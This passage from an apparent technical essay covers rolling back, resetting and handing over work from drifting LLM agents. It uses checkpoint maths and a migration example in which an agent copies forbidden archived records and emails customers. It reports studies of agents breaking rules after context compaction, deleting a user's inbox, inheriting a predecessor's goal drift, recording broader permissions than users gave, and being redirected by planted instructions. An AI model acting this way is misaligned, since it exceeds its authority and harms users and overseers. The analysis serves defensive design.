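All of these experiments score a run by whether the agent completed its task or answered correctly, and none counts how often agents broke their limits. A migration agent that moved every record correctly but emailed customers it should have left alone would count as a success, and resetting it would count as a mistake. The 216 settings in which continuing did better are good evidence about finishing coding tasks, but they are not enough to decide what to do with an agent that is exceeding its authority.

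The results on prediction carry over least, because predicting from the first 20,000 tokens whether a bug fix will eventually pass its tests is much harder than noticing that an agent has just written to an archived record. The extra work caused by a restart carries over fully, because a replacement has to redo what was discarded whatever the reason for the alarm.

Jain and Vedam allow an operator to value more than success, provided the operator fixes the values before testing the rule. That leaves room for a term for harm. For a flagged run, let $s$ be its chance of success if it continues, and $p$ the replacement's chance, as before. Let $m_C$ be the probability that the flagged run causes some particular harm from this point on, and $m_R$ the probability that the replacement does. Let $w$ be the cost of that harm, measured in completed tasks. A restart is worthwhile when

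$$(p - s) + w\,(m_C - m_R) > 0$$

The term $p - s$ is the change in the chance of finishing the task, and it is often negative. The other term is the value of the harm avoided. Neither term includes harm that has already happened, because restarting does not undo it.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 migration runs before any of them has sent an email. If they all continue, 80 finish the job and 25 email the wrong customers, with some doing both. If the harness restarts them all, 50 finish in the remaining budget and one emails the wrong customers. Restarting loses 30 migrations and prevents 24 wrong emails, so it is the right choice if one such email harms the company more than losing 1.25 migrations. An email that reveals private data to the wrong people probably does far more harm than that. If the email is a harmless duplicate notice, the company should let the runs continue.

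The answer also depends on how many alarms are real. If only two of the 100 flagged runs would have sent the email, and no replacement run sent it, restarting would still lose 30 migrations but prevent only two emails. Restarting would make sense only if each email were at least as bad as losing 15 migrations. With so many false alarms, it makes more sense to hold outgoing email for approval than to restart the agent.

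A restart is also less useful when the replacement is likely to make the same mistake. If the agents misread an ambiguous instruction, perhaps 20 of the 100 replacements would send the email too. Restarting would then prevent five emails but lose 30 migrations, and rewriting the instruction would help more than any reset.

The company can often reduce the lost progress by spending more. If it gives each replacement a full new budget and 80 of them finish, it loses no migrations and only has to weigh the 24 emails against the extra tokens and time. More spending cannot undo a sent email, so a reset that looks bad under a fixed budget may be well worth the added expense.

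None of these studies measured $m_C$ or $m_R$, so an operator has to estimate them. The operator could copy a sample of flagged runs into a test environment with outgoing email disabled, let the copies continue, and count how many finish and how many try to send the email. To estimate $p$ and $m_R$, the operator could run fresh attempts in the same environment with the budget a replacement would have. Running copies from earlier checkpoints would show how the chance of success changed over the run.

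## Choosing the point to roll back to

In the migration example, the deviation began at step 910 and the alarm came at step 970, so the checkpoint from step 950 is contaminated and the newest clean one is from step 900. But the operator has to pick a checkpoint without knowing when the deviation began.

The checkpoints available to the operator depend on how often the harness saves them and how many it keeps. Choosing well among them depends on finding when the problem began, which is much harder than noticing that something is wrong.

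### How often to save

The standard rule for spacing checkpoints comes from Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, who found computer centres relying on rules of thumb with no real justification. Frequent saving wastes time on checkpoints, and infrequent saving means repeating a lot of work after a failure. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the rule by adding the two losses. Let $c$ be the cost of a checkpoint, $C$ the interval between checkpoints and $\mu$ the mean time between failures. A failure falls halfway through an interval on average, so the loss per step is

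$$L(C) \approx \frac{c}{C} + \frac{C}{2\mu}, \qquad C^{*} = \sqrt{2c\mu}$$

The formula has the same shape as the one for the best run-length cap, with the time a checkpoint takes in place of the time a reset takes. Young applied it to an IBM 360/50 computer that ran for an average of 14.72 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint, and found that the best interval between checkpoints was 21 minutes. If an agent's checkpoint takes one step and a failure occurs every 1,000 steps on average, the best interval is $\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 1000}$, or about 45 steps, which is close to the 50-step interval in the migration example.

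Saving a checkpoint often takes far less time than running a step. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 0.84 and 1.07 seconds for two systems that save an agent's whole virtual machine. If a step takes 20 seconds, such a checkpoint takes about a twentieth as long, and the best interval between checkpoints falls to about ten steps.

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure almost immediately. That is reasonable for a crash, since a crashed program stops saving its state. But an agent that has misread its scope keeps running, and the harness keeps saving states that include the mistake.

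### Errors that get into the checkpoints

Supercomputer engineers have the same problem with silent errors, such as a flipped bit that changes a number in memory while the program keeps running. In *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?*, Lu, Zheng and Chien (2013) concluded that a system may need to keep two to more than a dozen checkpoints to recover from an acceptable share of such errors.

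Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that the best interval is still approximately Young's when detection is slow, if the system keeps every checkpoint. Each error wastes the full detection delay however often the system saves, so the delay does not affect the choice of interval. Their result corrected an earlier formula that assumed slow detection called for a different interval.

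Checkpoint spacing and detection delay both affect how many steps a rollback discards. With a 60-step delay and checkpoints 50 steps apart, a correct rollback discards 85 steps on average, 60 for the delay and 25 for the distance back to a clean checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps would reduce the average to 65. Keeping checkpoints 50 steps apart but cutting the delay to 20 steps would reduce it to 45.

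Most systems can't keep every checkpoint, and when they keep only a few, saving more often can leave them with no uncorrupted one to roll back to. Aupy and colleagues calculated this risk for a supercomputer that has an error every 8.76 hours, takes about 17.5 minutes on average to detect one, and keeps only its last three checkpoints. When a checkpoint takes ten minutes to save, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance of finding all three corrupted at some point in ten days of work is about one in 2,600. If a faster system saves in one minute, Young's formula shortens the interval to less than 35 minutes. The risk then rises to about one in two, because all three checkpoints can be saved between an error and its detection. Lengthening the interval to 111 minutes cuts the risk to one in 10,000 but raises the share of computing time lost from just under 10% to 15%.

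An agent harness that saves every ten steps and keeps three checkpoints would fail in the same way. By step 970 in the migration example, all three checkpoints would date from after step 910, and the operator would have to restart the whole job.

The number of checkpoints to keep follows from the longest possible delay. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, work this out for a detector that may miss an error at first but always catches it within a fixed time. If the alarm comes at most $D$ steps after the onset and the harness saves every $C$ steps, it needs

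$$k = \left\lceil \frac{D}{C} \right\rceil + 1$$

checkpoints, where the brackets mean rounding up. (Benoit and colleagues write $D - 1$ because they count the step with the error as part of the delay.) When the delay is no longer than the interval, two are enough, as Akturk and Karpuzcu (2017), in *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing*, also note. With $D = 60$ and $C = 50$, the harness needs three. The third matters when the onset falls just before a save. If the deviation began at step 945 and the alarm came at step 1,005, the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 950 would both contain it, and only the one at step 900 would be clean.

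With a known maximum delay, the operator can also choose which checkpoint to restore without finding the onset. At step 970, the onset can't have been earlier than step 910, so any checkpoint from before then is safe, and the newest is at step 900.

Agent monitors rarely guarantee a maximum detection delay. If 60 steps is the average delay instead of the maximum, and delays follow an exponential distribution, three checkpoints 50 steps apart will all contain the deviation in about 13% of cases. Keeping six cuts this to about 1%. Keeping a few much older checkpoints as well as the latest ones takes little extra storage and guards against longer delays. Aupy and colleagues suggest this approach for future study. Some deviations may never trigger an alarm, and no number of checkpoints helps with those.

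The alternative is to test the checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues consider running a check just before each save, so that the system stores only states that have passed. They also consider checking less often and testing the stored checkpoints after an alarm. These tests can work backwards from the newest checkpoint or use binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range each time. At step 970, the harness has saved 19 checkpoints. Working backwards would take two tests, at steps 950 and 900, while binary search would take four or five. Binary search is quicker only if the problem may have started much earlier.

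For a supercomputer, such a test might compare numbers against a physical law, but for an agent it has to judge meaning. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically consistent snapshot can still contain an outdated plan or a document that failed validation. The checkpoint at step 950 would pass any test for damaged files. To reject it, a person or model would have to read the context and notes and compare them with the instruction to leave archived records alone.

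### Locating the onset

If the operator has no limit on the delay and can't test each checkpoint reliably, someone has to work out from the transcript where the run went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested how well AI judges do this. They ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software issues and studied 47 failed runs on issues that the agent sometimes solved.

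For each failed run, they rebuilt the state after many of its steps, let the agent continue from there repeatedly, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{remaining budget}]$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. The curve starts at the agent's usual success rate on the issue and ends at zero. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop decisive. In one run, the agent had succeeded in nine of 32 continuations before step 6, when it ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. After that step, it succeeded in none of 32. Each curve took 331 continuations on average, including some that tested the judges' answers.

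Four OpenAI models then read the transcripts to find the first mistake in each. They named the decisive step in only seven of their 188 answers, an earlier step in 67, and a later one in 88. In the other 26, they found no mistake. Rolling back too far is the better error, since it discards sound work but also removes the mistake. A harness acting on the 88 late answers would have restored states in which most of the damage had already happened.

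The figure of seven understates the judges' accuracy, because many runs had no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47, the chance of success fell gradually. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their own measurement, it picked the same step only 28% of the time. They got better evidence by testing the judges' answers directly. They measured the chance of success before and after 95 of the steps the judges had named, and at 64 of them it did not fall. A human software engineer who labelled 30 of the failed runs did little better than the judges, placing two answers at the decisive drop.

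A rollback needs less precision than this, because the harness can only return to steps it has saved. In the migration example, any estimate that places the onset from step 901 to step 950 leads to the checkpoint at step 900. A judge that is off by 20 steps may still pick the right checkpoint.

Shen and colleagues also calculated how much success could improve if a harness used the measured curves to choose where to restart a failing run. The harness would restart at the earliest step where a fresh attempt with the remaining budget had a clearly better chance than continuing. On issues the agent sometimes solved, this raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting at the step a judge selected lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. The newest judges performed badly partly because they also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

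The gain from 0.44 to 0.57 is an upper estimate because it assumes that the harness never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and it relies on hundreds of continuations that no live harness has. In 240 real restarts, fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing, so restarting helped, but by less than predicted from the curves. These restarts began from scratch rather than from a later checkpoint, and they discarded only seven steps on average.

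They discarded so little because the runs went wrong early. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Usually the agent had only read something by then. In those runs, a harness that saves a checkpoint whenever files change would have saved none between the start of the task and the mistake. No run was longer than 100 steps, so if the harness had saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, the first would have come after the mistake in at least half the runs.

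To locate the onset in the migration example, the operator would have to count how many continuations touched archived records. Measuring success would not work, because an agent that copies those records can still finish the job. If the count rose sharply between steps 900 and 950, running eight continuations from each of three checkpoints in a test environment would show it fairly clearly. These 24 partial runs may be worthwhile for a long migration but not for a small bug fix.

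### Why going back may not be enough

An agent rolled back to a point before its mistake may make the same mistake again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would be a problem by examining 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. For each run, they recorded where the earliest fault that led to the failure entered, what evidence contradicted it, how the agents responded, and whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough.

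A separate instance of Claude annotated each transcript under a written protocol of 38 fields. It had to cite a place in the transcript for each step it named, and a program checked the format of every record. No human annotated a sample for comparison, so the error rate is unknown. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues compared Claude's answers with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Claude placed the origin earlier than the human labels did in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on.

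In those 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response completely removed the faulty state. Replanning is a poor substitute for a rollback. The agents typically replanned and chose a different next action but left the faulty belief in the context, so the problem returned in another form.

According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the fault was in state shared by several agents. These are Claude's judgments about what would have happened, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agents. The figure of 35 may be too low, because a model that samples its output can form a different plan on a second attempt,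 as some of Shen and colleagues' restarted agents evidently did, though no rollback would fix a garbled task description.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, sort deviations into three types that separate these cases. By rollback they mean restoring the context alone:

| Type of drift | What the agent did | Source of the error | Does restoring the context suffice? |
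|---|---|---|---|
| Transient read drift | Only read | A chance misstep | Yes |
| Persistent read drift | Only read | Something the agent will meet again, such as a planted instruction in an email | Only with a warning about the source |
| Write drift | Changed something in its environment | Either of these | No, because the changes remain |

Although the migration agent's deviation is write drift, rolling back its context and files would undo the copying, but not the email. An operator should therefore check whether the agent made any writes and whether the checkpoint covers each one.

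Whether a rollback helps also depends on what caused the error. If the agent misread a clear instruction by chance, the checkpoint at step 900 is a good place to resume. If it was following a comment in the old database with an instruction to migrate everything, it will find the comment again, and returning to an earlier checkpoint won't help unless the new context includes a warning.

### Searching backwards from the alarm

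El Hamraoui and colleagues also propose a procedure for finding the onset and choosing a response. It uses a small language model, separate from the agent, that performs a different role at each stage. Another detector has to supply a suspected onset. Suppose the harness uses the alarm at step 970 as that starting point:

1. The model reads the step and judges whether it fits the task.
2. If it doesn't, the model lists what the agent read and changed. For each change, it looks up the software's documentation and judges whether the agent could reverse it.
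3. The search moves back one step and repeats, stopping after a set number of steps in a row that fit the task.
4. The model reviews the findings and either chooses a step to roll back to or refers the case to a person with a report.

With a stopping rule of three steps, a perfect judge would work back through the deviation to step 910, find that steps 909, 908 and 907 fit the task, and stop. By then it would have read 64 steps and found both the copied records and the email. Because the agent had changed things, the procedure would refer the case to a person. If the agent had only read archived records, the harness would have restored the context from before step 910.

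Searching back from the alarm takes longer than searching back from an earlier step suggested by a detector, but it covers every change the agent made while deviating. If a detector suggested step 930, a search from there would still reach step 910 but would miss the email the agent sent at step 960.

Stopping the backward search after three good steps is risky when the deviation shows only now and then. Suppose one in five of the migration agent's steps, at random, touches an archived record, and the others look normal. For any bad step, there is a 51% chance that the three steps before it all look normal, in which case the search would stop inside the deviation. Requiring 20 good steps in a row lowers that chance to about 1% and adds only 17 steps to the search. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can return to its task for a while and then drift again, but their method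 assumes that every step after the onset is off-task.

One test of recovery used 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and music. A malicious instruction was planted in the agent's message history to cause a deviation. Without recovery, an agent running GPT-4o completed none of the tasks. When a trained two-billion-parameter model handled recovery, the agent completed 27.5% after transient read drift, compared with 35.3% without interference. The same model without the training recovered none, so the prompts alone were not enough at that size.

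Results for persistent drift depended on the agent's ability to use the warning. The GPT-4o agent completed 35% of tasks after recovery, compared with 42.5% without interference. An agent running the weaker GPT-4o mini completed 7.5%, compared with 20%. The procedure started from a suspected onset in every case, and a planted instruction produces a much sharper break than an agent gradually widening its own scope. The test did not cover recovery from write drift. The results show that a small model can choose a useful rollback point when given its approximate location, but finding that location is the hard part in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

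A harness can also use failed rollbacks to choose the next checkpoint. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), one model diagnoses the problem and another picks a checkpoint from a list limited to the suspected part of the run. The list leaves out proven dead ends and shows how many times the harness has returned to each checkpoint without success. If the migration agent resumed from step 950 and soon touched archived records again, the count for step 950 would be a reason to try step 900 next. This approach suits deviations that do little harm per step, because the agent deviates for a little longer after each wrong guess.

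### Rebuilding a state from the log

All of these methods need a reliable record of the run. The agent's own context is unreliable because compaction may have removed the relevant steps, and the agent's notes may repeat the mistake. An event log that the harness writes and the agent cannot edit is a better record.

Anthropic keeps the log for its hosted agents outside both the harness and the sandbox where the agents edit files, so after a crash a new harness can fetch the log and continue from the last event. The original messages remain available after compaction if the log has stored them.

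The log can also replace context checkpoints. In *L3M* (2026), software computes the text the model sees by processing the log from the beginning, so it can rewind by stopping at an earlier event. The harness can therefore rebuild the context at any step, including step 909, although it saves files only every 50 steps. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design that stores model and tool responses so that rebuilding a state requires no new model calls, which may give different answers. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that its toolkit for building coding agents takes less than a millisecond to save an event and under 20 milliseconds to recover after a crash.

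Files are harder to rebuild because the harness has to rerun the agent's commands, which can be slow and can give a different result. In DeltaBox's measurements, a method that copied files back and reran earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore, about half of it spent on the reruns. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying commands as separate operations because a command that depends on the network may behave differently the second time.

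The context and the files also have to come from the same step. If the harness restored the context from step 909 and the files from step 900, the context would show nine steps of copying whose results were missing from the database, and the agent might skip those records. To avoid this, the harness can cut the log at step 900 too, which loses nine sound steps. It can instead rerun the nine recorded commands and compare their output with the log, provided none of them affects anything outside the restored files. SecondChance checks tool outputs, database values and file fingerprints before it lets the model act, and a harness could do the same after any rollback.

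The events after step 900 should stay in the log even though the agent no longer sees them. If the deviation returns, the operator will need them to decide whether to roll back further or look for a cause that every checkpoint shares.

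## Notes, summaries and files that carry a deviation across a reset

In the migration example, a plain reset at step 970 may fail because the progress notes still contain the entry from step 940, which treats archived records as part of the job. But the rest of the file is useful because it lists which tables the agent has copied, which ones failed and where to resume. If the harness deletes the file, the next agent has to compare two databases to work out what is left to do.

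*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) reports that handoff material for unfinished coding tasks reduced the next agent's work, with a smaller effect on whether that agent solved the task. But a note can pass on a false belief, and a summary can leave out a rule that the old context contained.

### Imperfect repair

Maintenance engineers also model repairs that fall between a perfect repair, which leaves a machine "good as new", and a minimal repair, which leaves it "bad as old". *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) describes both extremes as exceptions in practice.

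In Brown and Proschan's 1982 model, as Lindqvist explains in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2006), each repair makes the machine as good as new with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it as bad as old, regardless of what happened before. For an agent, $p$ would be the chance that a reset removes a deviation, so removing one would take $1/p$ resets on average. This estimate is too low when the error is in the agent's notes, because further resets will probably fail until someone corrects the notes.

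Masaaki Kijima's models allow for partial repairs. They give a machine a virtual age, which is the age of an unrepaired machine in the same condition. In his second model, which *On the Decreasing Failure Rate property for general counting process* (2012) sets out, a repair removes a share of all the age accumulated so far. If a harness resets an agent every $T$ steps and a share $a$ of its virtual age survives each reset, its virtual age just after the $n$th reset is

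$$V_n = a\,(V_{n-1} + T)$$

Suppose an agent is reset whenever it reaches a cap of 50 steps, and each reset removes half its accumulated age. Its virtual age is 25 after the first reset, 37.5 after the second and 43.75 after the third. The age just after a reset approaches the solution of $V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V + 50)$, which is 50, so the age just before the next reset approaches 100. With perfect resets, the age would range from 0 to 50.

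The average age is therefore 75 instead of 25. If the hazard is proportional to age, deviations begin three times as often. To bring the average back to 25 without improving the resets, the operator would have to shorten the cap to about 17 steps. Each reset loses ten steps of work, so the agent would then get little done. Improving the handoff would be more effective.

In Kijima's first model, a repair removes only part of the age gained since the last repair. With the same numbers, each reset leaves 25 steps of age that no later reset removes, and the virtual age reaches 975 steps by the last reset of a 2,000-step job. A notes file that agents only add to resembles this model, because nobody revisits the old entries. A note that each agent rewrites in full is closer to the second model.

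Lindqvist points out that virtual age matters only if the hazard changes with age. If the hazard is constant, the operator only needs to know whether the handoff passes on an earlier misreading.

A reset can leave an agent worse than it was if the notes it keeps overstate what the user allowed. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that when users relaxed a safeguard for a single task, 69% to 94% of agents' notes, depending on the model, recorded a standing rule for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. The agent that wrote such a note may have done nothing wrong, but the next session starts with a permission the user never gave.

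### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used Arike and colleagues' trading simulation to test whether a capable model would notice its predecessor's mistake. The agent was instructed to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to care about emissions. The paper's version of the drift score measured only how much of the portfolio was in the wrong stocks at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to zero.

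The team first ran each model alone for 30 steps, with ten random seeds. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, drifted. The newer models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 families, stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

The team then took the transcript of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten steps, with the original instructions and the pressure still in place. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason before they answer, usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to making a profit.

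Another experiment showed that much of the problem can lie outside the context. The instructions were to cut emissions first and then switch to maximizing profit. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over. When the first phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten more steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, although their instructions covered the whole budget. Even an agent with a fresh context could easily have mistaken those shares for a deliberate choice.

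The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ordered a queue of patients, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Qwen3-235B did not, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered fully in only one of the two tests. Menon and colleagues suggest the effect differs because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they did not test this.

Choosing a model that obeys its standing instructions may do little to prevent inherited drift. In a direct test, agents received a user message that contradicted those instructions. Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user but were often better at resisting drift. Operators therefore have to test a model with a bad handoff to know how it handles one.

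Menon and colleagues passed on a full transcript, but a reset usually passes on a note. A note gives the agent fewer examples of the wrong behaviour to copy, but it may state the error as a conclusion and omit the evidence against it. In one set of tests in *The Memory Trap*, agents had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions that included one harmful item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either notes or transcripts from earlier sessions, and transcripts were slightly more harmful than notes for two Opus models. Shortening the handoff therefore isn't enough to make it safe.

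### Rules that a summary leaves out

Compaction can cause the opposite problem when the summary describes the task but omits a rule the agent had been following. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents then broke the rule. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent did harmless work until the harness compacted the history, and was then asked to do something the rule prohibited. A program checked the agent's action for a violation, so the main result did not depend on another model's judgment.

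None of the seven models broke the rule in any session while it was in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. Chen had a separate model check whether the summaries from five of the models, including some written under deliberate interference, still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule when it had survived, but broke it 38% of the time when it had not. When Chen removed the rule from one model's summaries by hand, violations rose to 60%, and when he restored it, they fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the conversation, caused the violations.

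The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Three agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of sessions when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in the main test, but it did in 53% of sessions when acting on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summaries. Each percentage comes from only 15 sessions, but the gap is large.

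The losses build up over a long run. In Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Violations of ordinary company rules, such as spending limits, rose most. One compaction raised them by 50 percentage points, compared with six for rules against plainly dangerous acts, which models tend to refuse anyway. The ban on touching archived records is an ordinary company rule, because copying an old record looks harmless to a model that has not seen the ban.

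Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a wider range of rules by inserting 15, one at a time, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tried kept 17% of the rules on average. Some of these histories were conversations joined together, which may have made a rule harder to recognise as important. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the rules that occurred naturally in real coding tasks. More rules survived in shorter histories, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set.

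Wang and colleagues also reproduced a failure reported in real use. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote that she had told her OpenClaw assistant, an open-source personal agent, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. They asked another agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them after compaction and a prompt to continue.

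The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of those 75 (37%) ended in deletions. When the summary kept the instruction, 2 of 25 sessions (8%) ended in deletions. The 37% rate is close to Chen's 38%, although the models and tasks were different. The experiment shows that compaction can cause this failure, but it cannot establish what happened inside Yue's agent.

Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction much more often than others. In the real coding sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) analyses, the next summary dropped 6.2% of users' feature requirements but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but not a lost ban, because obeying a ban leaves nothing in the files.

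Compaction does not explain every broken rule. In another test in the same work, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, but agents had begun to cheat before any compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives further evidence that compaction itself is not the problem, since agents never exceeded their authority in 100 runs where the compacted context kept all the restrictions.

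A reset avoids this loss for any rule in the original instructions, because the harness reinserts those instructions in full. It does not protect a rule that the user adds later. If the company had first mentioned the archived records in a message at step 300, the ban would have survived a reset at step 400 only if the handoff note included it.

### Protecting the original instructions

The most direct remedy for a lost rule is to store it where no summary can alter it. In Chen's version, called pinning, the harness keeps the rules in a separate list and inserts them word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and used about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the agents completed 99% of the permitted actions, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

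Wang and colleagues built the list of rules with a small model that reads each user message and copies out any lasting restriction. The model caught more than 90% of the rules, and agents given the list made the compliant choice 93% to 96% of the time. That is a large improvement for little computing time, but an operator with one critical rule should add it by hand rather than accept a 5% or 10% chance that the model misses it.

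Other text in the context can outweigh a restated rule. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait for approval in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. In one of their examples, the summary had wrongly described the job as deleting promotional email, and repeating the instruction does not correct that error.

Menon and colleagues found a clearer case of agents following a misleading history over a correct instruction. They ran agents for 15 steps with the goal of profit, then changed the standing instructions to call for lower emissions and left the transcript unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

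Protected instructions therefore defend well against omissions but less well against false notes. In the migration example, the new agent would see a ban on archived records in its instructions and a plan to copy them in its notes. The operator can add that the instructions take priority, but wording alone is not fully reliable. In Chen's tests, a later message that falsely claimed the operator's authority raised violations of pinned rules from zero to 17%, and marking the rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%. The harness should accept changes to the protected instructions only through a channel that the conversation cannot write to, and should itself block writes to archived records.

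### Recording where a note came from

The entry from step 940 is dangerous partly because it looks like the rest of the file. A new agent cannot tell whether "archived records are in scope" came from the company or was its predecessor's guess. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes research in which agents with plain-text memory lost track of sources, misattributed facts and assumed authority they did not have.

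Because the harness carries out each write, it can label the entry with its source, including the step number, the active context and what the agent had just read. It would then mark the entry as the agent's own inference at step 940, with no supporting message from the company. After an alarm, an operator who suspects that the deviation began after step 900 could remove every entry written after that step and keep the older ones.

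These labels have to be kept when the notes are rewritten. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries often omit the sources that a later audit or rollback would need. A summary of the progress notes might merge a company instruction and an agent's guess into one sentence. Removing the guess from the original file would then leave it in the summary. To prevent this, the harness has to record which notes each summary is based on and withdraw the summary when one of them turns out to be wrong.

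A source label also doesn't show whether an entry is accurate. The overly broad permissions in *The Memory Trap* began as real instructions from users, so a label naming the user would have made them look more trustworthy. Storing the user's exact words beside the agent's version would help more, because a reader could see that the permission covered only one task.

### Rolling back the notes

If the harness keeps every version of the notes file, an operator can restore the version from step 900 even when the entry from step 940 has spread through later edits. Few researchers have worked on this kind of rollback. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by what each did with an agent's stored information. They found 269 that dealt with retrieving it, but only 27 that included any rollback mechanism and none that measured how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

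The count is not exhaustive, and it combines three tasks: restoring stored information, undoing a partly finished workflow and reversing effects on the outside world. But many of the searches targeted recovery and related subjects, so the shortage is probably real. El Hamraoui and colleagues did measure recovery in their AppWorld tests, though they restored the agent's context and not its long-term notes.

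Restoring an old version of an agent's memory can undo corrections as well as errors. If a user withdraws a permission on Tuesday and the operator then restores Monday's version, the agent has the permission again. Ding and colleagues list this among the ways recovery itself can do harm. Permissions and corrections from users therefore belong in a separate store that a rollback of the agent's notes does not change.

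Keeping old versions also conflicts with deleting data. A permanent history helps an operator trace when an error entered the notes, but the migration notes may name customers who later ask the company to erase their details. The company then has to remove those details from old versions and from any summaries based on them, and a log that allows no changes would prevent this.

### Having something else write the note

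A deviating agent is poorly suited to write the note that will guide its replacement, so the harness can give a separate model the event log and the original instructions to write it from. Writing from the log also prevents losses that build up over several handoffs. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* describes experiments in which agents worked out rules and passed them along a chain. With six models from two providers, most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the record removed it.

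The separate model still reads the deviating agent's reasoning, and it may accept a confident statement that archived records are in scope. Having another model check the finished note helps but leaves large gaps. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, gave agents harmful goals and found that a normal successor acted on such a goal in 71% of runs when the notes were not audited and in 34% when a model audited them. *The Memory Trap* adds that how broadly a note is worded does not reliably predict whether it will lead to unsafe actions, so an operator should also test what agents do after reading it.

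Ordinary software can write part of the note without interpreting anything. A short program could count the records in each database by table and status, list the failed copies and give the next agent an accurate account of progress. The counts would also show that the new database contained archived records, contrary to the instructions. The program cannot supply the previous agent's reasoning, such as why it skipped a table, or tell the next agent which repair it had already tried.

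The note can refer the new agent to the log for anything it leaves out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that does not know what a summary removed has little reason to look for it. It also warns that a summary can change what appears settled and how cautious the agent should be. A note is less likely to present a guess as a fact if it lists open questions and the steps in the log where the evidence is.

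### Discarding all the notes

Deleting every note is certain to remove the entry from step 940, but it leaves the archived records in the new database. The next agent may infer that those records belong there, much as Menon and colleagues' agents kept the shares they had inherited. Removing the files too is a clean restart, which loses the work from all 970 steps. In the coding experiments with *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, offering the old edits to the new agent worked much better than discarding them.

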